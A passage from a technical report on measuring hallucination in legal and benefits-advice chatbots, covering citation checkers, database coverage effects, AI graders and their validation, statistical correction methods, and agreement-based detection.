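| Misrepresentation | The case does not say what the brief claims | 83.2% |
| Wrong page | The case is right but the cited page is not | 52.8% |

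Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors. This is its recall, or sensitivity. Its F1 score, which combines recall *R* with precision *P* (the share of its flags that are correct), was 55.0%. The formula is

*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

so *P* = 0.55 × 0.844 / (2 × 0.844 − 0.55), or about 41%. This matches the 40.8% that Liu and colleagues report.

About 41 of every 100 passages this checker flags contain an error. A lawyer who deleted everything it flagged would remove more good material than bad, so each flag is only a reason to look the passage up. The proportion of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary use, because errors would be rarer than in the benchmark, where about a quarter of the citations contained one. If only one citation in 20 were wrong and the checker flagged sound citations as often as it did in the test, about nine flags in ten would be false alarms.

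GPT-5 had trouble catching wrong page numbers, largely because free databases often lack the official ones. It also missed one in six misrepresentations, which is more serious because a brief that misstates what a court decided could affect the outcome of a case. Some errors were missed because GPT-5 reached its step limit, which happened on 29.5% of excerpts.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had higher precision than GPT-5 (76.1%) but lower recall (62.8%) when running on Claude Opus 4.8. Its F1 was also higher, at 68.8%. A court clerk checking a stack of filings might prefer Claude Code because it raises fewer false alarms, but a lawyer checking her own brief might still prefer GPT-5 because it misses less.

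Neither checker's flag count accurately measured the hallucination rate. GPT-5 flagged about twice as many passages as there were errors, and Claude Code flagged about 17% fewer. The true error rate in these briefs was about 25%, but counting flags would give roughly 51% with GPT-5 and 20% with Claude Code.

### When the database is incomplete

Lookup tools often treat a source as nonexistent when they cannot find it. CourtListener lacks about 10% of the genuine citations in Liu and colleagues' briefs, including 132 in the test portion. A simple lookup tool would have flagged all 132 as hallucinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker checker than GPT-5, flagged 65.9% of them. GPT-5 flagged 25%, or 33 citations, in part because it looked for the missing cases elsewhere. Those 33 are only a small part of the several hundred false alarms implied by its precision.

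Suppose a builder checks a benefits chatbot's citations against a database that lacks a tenth of the pages the chatbot cites. The builder would count the missing pages as hallucinations and report a 10% hallucination rate, even if every cited page existed.

Ovcharov (2026) shows in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* that this effect can account for almost all of a published rate. The study first had four commercial models each answer 100 legal questions in Ukrainian. Software extracted the citations to articles of Ukraine's legal codes and constitution and looked them up in a database built from court decisions. With one exception for the constitution, an article was in the database only if at least one of the collected decisions cited it. Each answer's score was the share of its citations that the database contained, and each model's score was the average over its answers.

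The first database held about 467,000 citation records from roughly 33,000 decisions. Between 15% and 21% of the models' citations looked like hallucinations when checked against it. Within ten weeks, a routine update had replaced it with a database of 331 million records from 58 million decisions. Ovcharov ran the same 400 answers through the same software, and the apparent hallucination rate fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%.

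The databases also differed in the types of law they covered, so Ovcharov isolated the effect of size by simulation. The simulation kept a random share *p* of the large database's records. An article with *k* records then stays in the database with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Given the sparse database's size, *p* is about 0.0015. An article with 100 records in the large database therefore has about a 14% chance of appearing in the sparse one, and an article with 1,000 records has about a 78% chance. As a result, a real article that courts seldom cite will usually look invented. The simulated scores were within 0.018 of the models' actual scores on average, although the simulation used no information about the sparse database except its size.

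Ovcharov used a separate register of legislation to find out which database was right. An earlier version of the study had checked 54 citations that the sparse database flagged, and all 54 articles were real. The citations came from a fifth system, whose answers are not among the 400 because it retrieved material from the court decisions used to build that database. The dense database flagged only four citations, one from each of the four models. Two were fabrications, including Article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at Article 193. The third was a real article that none of the collected decisions cited. The fourth may have been a repealed article, but Ovcharov could not confirm this.

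The dense database flagged only one of the 361 to 483 articles each model cited, which was too few to rank the models. Amazon's Nova Lite came last, at 98.9%, because its flagged citation was the only one in its answer, so that answer scored zero. Nova Pro came first, at 99.9%, because its flagged citation was in an answer with many others. Ovcharov resampled the 100 questions 5,000 times and found that chance could explain the difference between any two models.

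Scores with the sparse database didn't reliably separate the models either. They were further apart, from 79.1% to 85.5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest, but those differences could also have been chance. A larger set of questions might separate the models, but it would only show which one invents article numbers least often, and all four did so very rarely.

The earlier version of the study published the higher rates, which seemed credible partly because they resembled the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found through expert review. That resemblance was a coincidence, since the experts were mostly counting different errors. Ovcharov now recommends that anyone who publishes such a rate also give the database's size and date. Nobody can rerun the original test, because the update overwrote the sparse database.

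### Whether the source applies

A benefits chatbot that can cite only pages from its own collection will pass every check that its sources exist, however bad its advice is. Evaluators still need to check whether the page supports the claim and whether it applies to this user now. In *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) address the second question, arguing that evaluators should judge a legal claim by whether an authority licenses it in the user's situation.

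In the main example, a user has lost a US federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A system could answer yes and cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule is real and does set a 30-day deadline for appeals, but the next paragraph, 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A user who asked on day 40 and relied on the answer would give up an appeal they could still file.

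Taranukhin and Shwartz define warrant as a relation *W*(*c*, *a*, *k*) between a claim *c*, an authority *a* and the context *k* in which the claim is made. The authority warrants the claim if it exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current, and has the status that the answer gives it. An answer that presents a dissenting judge's opinion as binding law, for example, fails the last condition.

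They assess the whole response separately, because a system can avoid every unwarranted claim by refusing to answer. If the user in their example had not said who the other party was, a good reply would give the 30-day rule, state the exception and ask who it was. A flat refusal would withhold information the system could safely give.

The same thing can happen with the benefits chatbot. Suppose a claimant in Scotland asks how long she has to challenge a benefit decision. The chatbot replies that she has one month and links to a page that gives this limit for England and Wales. Another page in the collection gives 42 days for the Scottish benefit she receives, but the search step did not find it.

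| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the linked page exist? | Yes |
| Does the page give a limit of one month? | Yes |
| Does the answer agree with the passages supplied to the model? | Yes |
| Does the limit apply to this claimant? | No |

The answer is faithful and its citation is genuine, but a claimant on day 35 would wrongly conclude that she was too late. A checker that searched the whole collection would find both limits, but would still have to work out which one applied to her. If the builder had labelled every page with the places and dates it covers, software could compare those labels with the claimant's details. If she had not said where she lived, the collection could not show which limit applied, and the chatbot should have asked her.

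The appeal example doesn't show how often a real and relevant source leads to wrong advice. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried out their labels on six prompts with 18 answers, all of which they wrote themselves and some of which they designed to contain this kind of error. They say their case would be weaker if warrant checks on real systems rarely changed the results of simpler checks.

Taranukhin and Shwartz also consider the objection that law is too contested for people to label consistently. They propose adding a label for unsettled questions and penalising a system only if it presents a disputed position as settled. Inconsistent labelling is less of a problem for benefits advice, where most questions about rates, limits and deadlines have a definite answer once the claimant's circumstances are known. They suggest benefit eligibility thresholds as one of the first areas to test.

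A harder objection to answer is that warrant checks bring back some of the expert work that lookups were meant to replace. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a test with 250 prompts would take 125 to 250 expert hours. They would let software extract the claims and propose labels, but would still have legally trained reviewers confirm the labels on high-risk claims, such as those about deadlines or eligibility. The builder of a benefits chatbot could save some of that time by having an adviser record each rule's conditions once, then reusing the record to check every answer that relies on the rule. The adviser would have to update the record whenever the rule changed.

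## Language models as graders

An automated grader is a language model instructed to mark another model's answers. It can do marking that needs some judgement, such as checking whether an answer leaves out a condition. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a test of the medical summaries in Google's search results, used GPT-4.1 to check 3,474 summaries against 41,180 criteria, with the same instructions every time. Physicians would have needed almost 700 hours to do this, assuming one minute per criterion.

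In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. But the evaluators were choosing which of two chatbot replies they preferred, and people can prefer a wrong reply.

### From marking scheme to verdict

The grader receives a question, an answer to mark, and either a reference answer or a list of criteria to mark it against. For the pensioner who asked about her winter fuel payment, one criterion might be "says that the £35,000 threshold applies to total taxable income". The grader marks whether the answer meets each criterion, and software adds up the results. An expert still has to write the criteria, but only once per question.

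Yes-or-no criteria are safer than marks out of ten. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10. Comparison with human scores showed that its ten levels amounted to only three distinct ones, so a rise from 7 to 8 on such a scale may not reflect any improvement.

The builder then has to validate the grader by asking experts to mark a sample of the same answers without seeing its grades. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians who had not helped write the criteria each marked 159 answers. The researchers scored each physician against the other two to set a human standard for the grader. They would accept the grader if it did at least as well as the lower quartile of the physicians, or if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The second condition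 is too lenient, because a smaller sample widens the interval and makes a poor grader easier to accept.

As with human markers, raw agreement can mislead. If a chatbot is right 97% of the time, a grader that passes every answer will agree with the experts 97% of the time but find no errors. More generally, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a grader with 85% agreement can put the error rate up to 15 percentage points too high or too low. Validation should therefore report both sensitivity (the share of wrong answers the grader flags) and specificity (the share of right answers it passes).

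### How well graders match experts

OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of chatbot answers to health questions, includes physicians' labels for validating graders. For each of 29,511 pairs of a response and a criterion, two to five physicians labelled the criterion "met" or "not met". Researchers measure a grader's agreement with the physicians by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, so a grader can't score well by always choosing the more common label.

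GPT-4.1, the original grader, scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* got 0.707 when it repeated the test on 3,000 of the pairs. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for the open model Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for physicians scored against colleagues who had labelled the same pair. On this measure, a grader matches a physician slightly better than another physician does. Random guessing would score 0.5 if the labels were evenly split, so 0.7 is only moderate agreement. The order was reversed on 52 of the cases, where *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found that graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 and the physicians' agreement with each other was 0.728.

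The published physician marks cover only the 34 criteria that HealthBench applies across many conversations. In the Google study, 85% of the criteria were each written for a single conversation. *MeditronFO* reports that Gemma-4-31B graded such conversation-specific criteria more leniently than GPT-4.1, and the physician marks can't show which grader was right. Scores from different graders are therefore not comparable.

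The human standard for judging a grader can be low, as a clinical study from October 2026 shows. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (Jang, Joshi and Yu, 2026) used Gemma-4-31B to check the reasoning that models gave for their answers. Two of the researchers independently labelled samples of 100 to 150 items for each type of error, without seeing the grader's labels.

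| Type of error | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between grader and people |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is false or has no support | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Claim conflicts with the patient's notes | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Two claims contradict each other | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The grader did at least as well as the two researchers on all three types, but the researchers agreed with each other on only 64% of labels for the first two types and 72% for the third. When the exam's own explanation did not settle a claim, the grader searched 346,691 medical passages and labeled it again, but the researchers did not check these later labels.

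*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader for a chatbot that advises Indian consumers on their legal rights. For each reply, the grader retrieves twice as many documents as the chatbot used, summarises the conversation so far and lists suspect statements. It then rates the severity of each statement from 1 to 5 and drops any rated below 4. When a user asked about consumer courts in Tripura, the chatbot gave the location of a commission, two phone numbers and an offer of further help. The documents supported none of these, so the grader listed them all, but the severity step removed the offer of help.

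Anaokar and colleagues tested HalluDetect and two existing detectors on 115 conversations between legal experts and the chatbot.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluDetect, using GPT-4o mini | 54.3% | 94.3% | 68.92% |
| LettuceDetect | 30.6% | 96.9% | 46.5% |
| HHEM 2.1 | 27.9% | 98.4% | 43.5% |

The two older detectors were designed for single questions and often flagged polite phrases or clarifying questions. HalluDetect raised fewer false alarms, but nearly half of its flags were wrong. It flagged an email address that the user had supplied earlier, and it missed a false street address for an Air India office. Its measured recall may be too high, because the annotators used its output when they looked for hallucinations and may have overlooked ones it missed.

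With that precision and recall, HalluDetect produces about 1.7 flags for every real hallucination. The researchers then used it to compare five chatbot designs and reported 0.42 hallucinations per reply for the best design and 0.82 for the basic one. Those figures count flags, so the real numbers would be about 0.24 and 0.47 if the same ratio held. But a design that triggered more false flags would look worse than it was.

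*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model with lawyers as graders. Four models answered 50 questions that people in Bangladesh had posted in a legal help group on Facebook. Gemini 2.5 Pro and three lawyers scored the answers out of five.

| Model | Grader's average | Lawyers' average |
|---|---|---|
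| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.61 | 4.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.77 | 3.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.27 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.18 | 3.38 |

The lawyers' and the grader's rankings differ only at the top, where the lawyers ranked GPT-4.1 Mini first and the Gemini grader ranked the Gemini model first. The grader's choice might be favouritism, but the difference in its scores was small enough to be chance (*p* = 0.355), and the study had no second grader from another company. The lawyers' preference was clearer (*p* = 0.001 in the same test). The scores differed most on completeness, where the grader gave both models 2.94 and the lawyers gave GPT-4.1 Mini 4.33 and Gemini 3.88. Answers were limited to five sentences, and the lawyers may have made more allowance for that.

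### Known biases and shared errors

Graders can rely too heavily on the reference answer. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro's grades agreed with those of medical experts at a kappa of 0.649. When they disagreed, the experts had usually focused on clinically important errors, while the grader had relied more on overlap with the reference's wording and often missed errors the reference did not cover. Such a grader might pass an answer about benefits that repeats the official guidance and then invents a requirement for two proofs of address.

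Graders' performance also varies by criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study in which the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and another in which more than 400 physicians' ratings of real cases differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. In earlier work cited by *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), agreement with human annotators on 270 medical questions ranged from 68% to 99%, depending on the model and the aspect of safety. Graders seem to be weak at finding hallucinations. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports that they do it unreliably in clinical summaries. Builders can't assume that a grader validated for clarity or tone will measure hallucination rates accurately.

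*Metric Match* (2026) lists three well-known biases: graders may favour an answer because of its position in a comparison, because it is longer, or because the same model wrote it. Position bias is the easiest to deal with, since the builder can swap the answers and run the comparison again.

The effect of length is harder to correct. Some benchmarks estimate how much length affects the grader's scores and subtract that effect, but this can remove a real difference in quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested this correction on news summaries that people had already rated. The better summaries tended to be longer, and after the correction the grader identified fewer of the best ones (43%, down from 52%). An answer about benefits may likewise be longer because it includes the exceptions. The same paper found that GPT-4o mini changed 8% of its verdicts when run with ordinary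 randomness, so a grader may mark the same answer differently even when its instructions haven't changed.

A grader may also miss errors made by a model from its own family because both have the same gaps in knowledge. Using a grader from another company should help, but errors overlap between companies too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 HealthBench verdicts that one grader got wrong. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote among the three did not beat the best single grader on any dataset tested, but the researchers had picked that grader using the same data, which gave it an advantage.

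### Correcting the flagged rate

If the builder knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra can correct its hallucination rate. Let *r* be the true share of wrong answers. The grader flags a share *Se* (its sensitivity) of those. It also wrongly flags a share 1 − *Sp* of the right answers, where *Sp* is its specificity. The total share it flags is therefore

*f* = *r* × *Se* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *Sp*).

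Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 20% of a benefits chatbot's answers as wrong, the true error rate is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.60, or 16.7%. In 1,000 answers, 167 would be wrong. The grader would flag 117 of these, along with 83 right answers, for a total of 200.

If specificity is 0.85 instead, the same 20% implies a true rate of 0.05 / 0.55, or 9.1%. At 0.80, it implies a true rate of zero, because false alarms would account for every flag. When most answers are right, a small change in specificity can change the estimate substantially. A grader with a specificity of 0.97 would flag 3% of the answers from a chatbot that never hallucinated.

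Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw rate is too high when errors are rare and too low when they are common. With the first grader above, the two kinds of mistake cancel out at a true error rate of 25%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee and colleagues use "sensitivity" and "specificity" the other way round, because they count right answers rather than wrong ones.

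In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, two of the researchers marked GPT-4o's answers against official ones and found 28.0% wrong. The automated grader flagged 37.9%, mainly because it failed answers that were correct but not specific enough. Its sensitivity was 96.8% and its specificity 85.0%. With these values, the formula corrects 37.9% to 28.0%, a match that is guaranteed because all the numbers come from the same answers. The formula is useful when the builder applies that sensitivity and specificity to thousands of answers that nobody has marked by hand.

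### Why the expert sample still matters

Sensitivity and specificity have to come from answers that experts have marked, and a small sample gives only rough estimates of them. The uncertainty then carries over into the corrected rate. If *n* is the number of answers the grader has marked, and experts have found *a* wrong answers and *b* right ones in their sample, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

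[*f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + *r*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*a* + (1 − *r*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*b*] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

Having the grader mark more answers reduces only the first term. In the 16.7% example, if the grader has marked 10,000 answers and experts have marked 200 of them, the 95% margin of error is about ±7.8 percentage points. Counting the errors the experts found in their 200 answers, without using the grader at all, would give a margin of about ±5.2 points. The formula gives a wider margin because it uses the expert marks only to measure the grader and ignores their direct evidence about the chatbot.

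Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected rate is more precise than expert marks alone. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, and none was accurate enough for the correction to improve precision. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, so whether the correction helps depends on the task as well as the grader.

The formula's denominator, *Se* + *Sp* − 1, is known as Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags right and wrong answers equally often. When *J* is small, the formula magnifies every error in the estimates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that *J* can also change with the model being graded. Gemma 4 31B graded exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In maths its *J* was 0.64 for one and 0.67 for the other, but in biology it was 0.18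 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen. Mistral Large, which belongs to a different model family, showed a similar gap (0.09 against 0.38), so the cause may be that Gemma 3's biology answers were harder to grade, not that Gemma 4 overlooks its own family's errors.

A grader's accuracy figures, measured on one model, can mislead when reused for another. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, reusing them led to an estimate that ranked the two models' accuracy in the wrong order, with high confidence. The builder of a benefits chatbot therefore needs experts to mark some of its new answers after each major model update, even if the grader hasn't changed.

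### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the expert marks more fully. It starts with the grader's error rate on a large set of answers, then corrects it by the average difference between the experts' marks and the grader's on a small set that both have marked. Suppose the grader flags 20% of 10,000 answers as wrong. In a random sample of 200 more, it flags 21%, but experts find only 17% wrong. The grader's rate is 4 percentage points too high in the sample, so the method subtracts 4 points from the original 20% and estimates that 16% of answers are wrong.

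This works even if the grader is badly biased, because the sample measures the bias. A poor grader would add noise, though, so *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the version with a weight, λ:

estimate = λ × (grader's rate on the large set) + (experts' rate on the sample) − λ × (grader's rate on the sample).

When λ is 0, the grader has no influence, and when λ is 1, the estimate is the 16% above. Software picks the value that gives the smallest variance. For a grader with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.90, that value is about 0.5, and the estimate is 10% + 17% − 10.5% = 16.5%.

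With the best λ, the method should do no worse than expert marks alone. The table shows the 95% margins of error for a true rate of 16.7%, with 200 expert marks and 10,000 automated ones.

| Method | Sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.90 | Sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert marks alone | ±5.2 points | ±5.2 points |
| Correction formula | ±7.8 points | ±2.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.3 points | ±2.2 points |

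*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses the gain as an effective sample size, the number of expert marks that would give the same precision without a grader. With 200 expert marks, the effective sample size is about 290 for the weaker grader and about 1,100 for the stronger one.

The method requires the expert sample to resemble the answers whose error rate the builder wants to know. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased if the experts marked a batch with a different error rate, such as an old set of unusually hard questions. The correction formula still works in that case, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both batches.

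### How much expert marking a grader can save

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the grader's marks and the experts'. Dorner and colleagues prove that, however many answers the grader marks, an unbiased estimate can make each expert mark worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

marks. Put another way, the number of expert marks needed falls by about ρ² × 100%, a rule of thumb given in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). For the weaker grader in the table, ρ² is 0.31, so the builder would need 31% fewer.

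Their main result is that a grader can at most halve the number of expert marks needed if it agrees with the experts no more often than the chatbot is right. This is a problem for anyone testing a very accurate system. If a chatbot is right 97% of the time, even a grader that agrees with the experts 97% of the time can at best halve the expert work. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 would also only about halve it, so estimating a 3% error rate to within one percentage point would take about 550 expert-marked answers instead of 1,100.

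In practice the savings were often smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible saving on two benchmarks, a multiple-choice exam and a test of chatbot replies. It exceeded a factor of two only when leading models graded a much weaker one. The models they tested date from 2024, but the limit is mathematical. A better grader can exceed it only if it is more accurate at marking than the chatbot is at answering.

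A good reference answer can make that possible, because comparing an answer with an official one is usually easier than answering the question. In the statute test, GPT-4o was right 72% of the time and the grader agreed with the human markers 88% of the time. Dorner and colleagues' formula implies that each human mark there could have been as informative as about 2.3 human marks used without the grader. The saving is greatest when the builder can reuse the reference answers after every update.

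*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a simpler method, using the grader's marks to choose which answers the experts should read. The builder of the benefits chatbot could have the weaker grader sort 10,000 answers, then send experts 100 flagged answers and 100 passed ones. If the grader flags 20% of the answers, and experts find that 58% of the flagged sample and 6% of the passed sample are wrong, the estimated overall error rate is 0.20 × 58% + 0.80 × 6%, or about 16%. The margin of error would be around 4.3 points, the same as with prediction-powered inference.

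## Agreement, known-answer questions and outcomes

If the builder of a benefits chatbot has 10,000 answers but no reference answers and nobody qualified to mark them, the easiest check is to ask the chatbot each question again. A model that makes up an answer will often make up a different one the next time.

### Asking the same question several times

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a score. Software samples ten answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

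*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ.

If eight of the chatbot's ten answers give a savings limit of £16,000 and two give £6,000, then *H* = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. *H* would be 2.30 if all ten answers were different and 0 if they were identical, even if all ten were wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the score to catch errors that vary at random. For example, when they asked a model what the drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the right form of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. They say the score does not help when a model is consistently wrong, as when it has learned a common misconception. Retrieval can cause consistent errors too. If the search step finds last year's page every time, all ten answers will repeat the old savings limit. The score can also raise false alarms. In one case the software put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and treated the model as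 uncertain, although both answers were right.

Researchers usually report the AUC of such scores, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. Farquhar and colleagues' method had an average AUC of 79.0% across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 69.8% for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

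Later results vary widely. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, got 75.2% to 88.4% on trivia questions, depending on which of four small models answered. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 detection methods on 17 datasets. Semantic entropy scored 58.7% to 66.0% on question answering and 51.3% to 61.2% on writing from retrieved documents, which is closer to what an advice system does. They took five samples per question instead of ten and used a wider mix of questions, which may explain part of the drop.

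*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) reports the lowest figures, from a test of six detection methods on 600 answers from four compact models. The methods' average AUC was 54.5% for questions people had typed into Google, 60.0% for questions that invite common misconceptions and 66.0% for school science. Semantic entropy scored 52.7% overall, and only after Cherif reversed the score, because these models' wrong answers varied slightly less than their right ones. A builder would need some answers marked right or wrong to discover that the score needed reversing.

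Phillips and colleagues show why a better threshold would not solve the problem. Many of one model's answers, right and wrong, had almost zero entropy, so no threshold could separate them. The researchers also set a strict limit on another model's error rate for biomedical questions and let it answer only when its entropy was low enough, but its error rate stayed well above the limit.

Larger models can be consistently wrong too. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 members of a graduate course drew 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 models. The questions included graduate-level science questions with four options each. On 77% of these, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, but the agreed answer was right only 52% of the time. Across all the science questions, its most common answer was right 48% of the time, so high agreement was only a weak sign of accuracy. The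 smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave consistent answers less often and was slightly more accurate.

Some of that agreement reflected the position of the options rather than their content. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 kept choosing the same content on only 56% of questions. Agreement was still positively correlated with accuracy in all twelve of Ding's comparisons, so it could help a builder decide which answers to send to an expert first, but it can't show that an answer is right.

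### Automated confidence scores

Vendors sometimes market an automated confidence score attached to each answer as a "trust score", but it doesn't include any measure of users' trust. The score is typically computed from one or more of the signals below. The right-hand column gives Li and colleagues' question-answering results across four models.

| What the software computes | AUC |
|---|---|
| The confidence the model states in words | 61.9% to 68.5% |
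| Spread of sampled answers over meanings (semantic entropy) | 58.7% to 66.0% |
| Whether other sampled answers contradict the main one | 62.6% to 73.7% |
| How probable the model found the words it wrote | 66.6% to 76.0% |
| The probability the model gives to "false" when asked about its own answer | 68.5% to 76.9% |
| A classifier's reading of the model's internal activity | 74.0% to 81.0% |

The classifier did best on most of the models, but it has to learn from answers someone has already marked and needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to a model seldom provide. Li and colleagues used an automated grader to decide which answers were right, so the grader's mistakes affect every row.

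A high AUC would still not make the score a probability that an answer is correct. When Cherif sorted answers by how well they matched other samples, the top eighth had an average confidence of 93%, but 36% of them were wrong. The "93%" that a chatbot displays beside an answer may be a measure of how similar five drafts were. To turn such scores into a hallucination rate, the builder must measure how often answers with each score are wrong, which again requires marked answers.

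### Asking a second model

A second model may be right where the first is wrong. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%, so an answer they agree on is right 64 / 68 = 94% of the time. But if their errors overlap more, so that both are wrong on 12% of questions, both are right on 72%, and an agreed answer is right only 72 / 84 = 86% of the time.

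The difference depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. When both models have the same error rate *e*, it becomes

share both get wrong = *e*² + *ρ* × *e*(1 − *e*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The 12% in the example corresponds to *ρ* = 0.5. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, had average correlations of 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder one. At those values an agreed answer in the example would be right 86% to 87% of the time, so the pessimistic case is close to what Chen measured.

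When a question has more than two possible answers, two wrong models can disagree with each other, but they often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. At that rate, an answer the models agreed on in the 12% example would be right about 91% of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

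Choosing a checker from another company helps only a little. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another comparison, that share rose slightly. The checker's own error rate also mattered, and it varied widely between pairs.

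Adding more models brings rapidly diminishing returns. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

This number could not exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, however many such models the panel had. When all nine models gave the same verdict, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli counted a verdict as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. Those people had disagreed on many of the test sentences, so the accuracy figures are probably lower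 than they would be for plain factual questions.

Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed the same 17 problems (5.2%). No vote among the models could have produced a right answer to any of those 17.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that models share some errors without knowing the correct answers. They put two opposite claims to each model separately, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error. A builder could do the same with "£17,000 in savings rules out this benefit" and "£17,000 in savings does not rule out this benefit". Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true claim. The check proves an error rate of at least 6%. It misses the other four pairs because both models reject the true claim, which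 looks the same as agreeing on the right answer. In the researchers' tests, the check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' text answers, after they corrected for a tendency to say yes.

### Questions with known answers

A builder can test a chatbot on questions with known answers instead of looking for signs of error. An adviser might answer 300 questions once, and a layperson or a program could then grade every new version of the chatbot against those answers.

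Questions with no answer are especially easy to mark. If the builder invents a "Household Warmth Supplement" and asks how to claim it, any reply that gives instructions is wrong. Magesh and colleagues' question about the fictional Judge Wilgarten worked the same way. A question can also contain a false premise about something real, such as "Why did the government abolish the savings limit?" when the limit still applies. The reply should correct the premise rather than invent a reason.

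The result depends heavily on which questions the builder plants. Cherif put 50 questions from each of three public tests to the same four models. The models were wrong 93% of the time on TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, 74% of the time on the Google questions and 2.5% of the time on multiple-choice school science. An equal mix of the three would give these models an error rate of 56.5%, while a test with nine science questions for every misconception question would give the same models about 12%.

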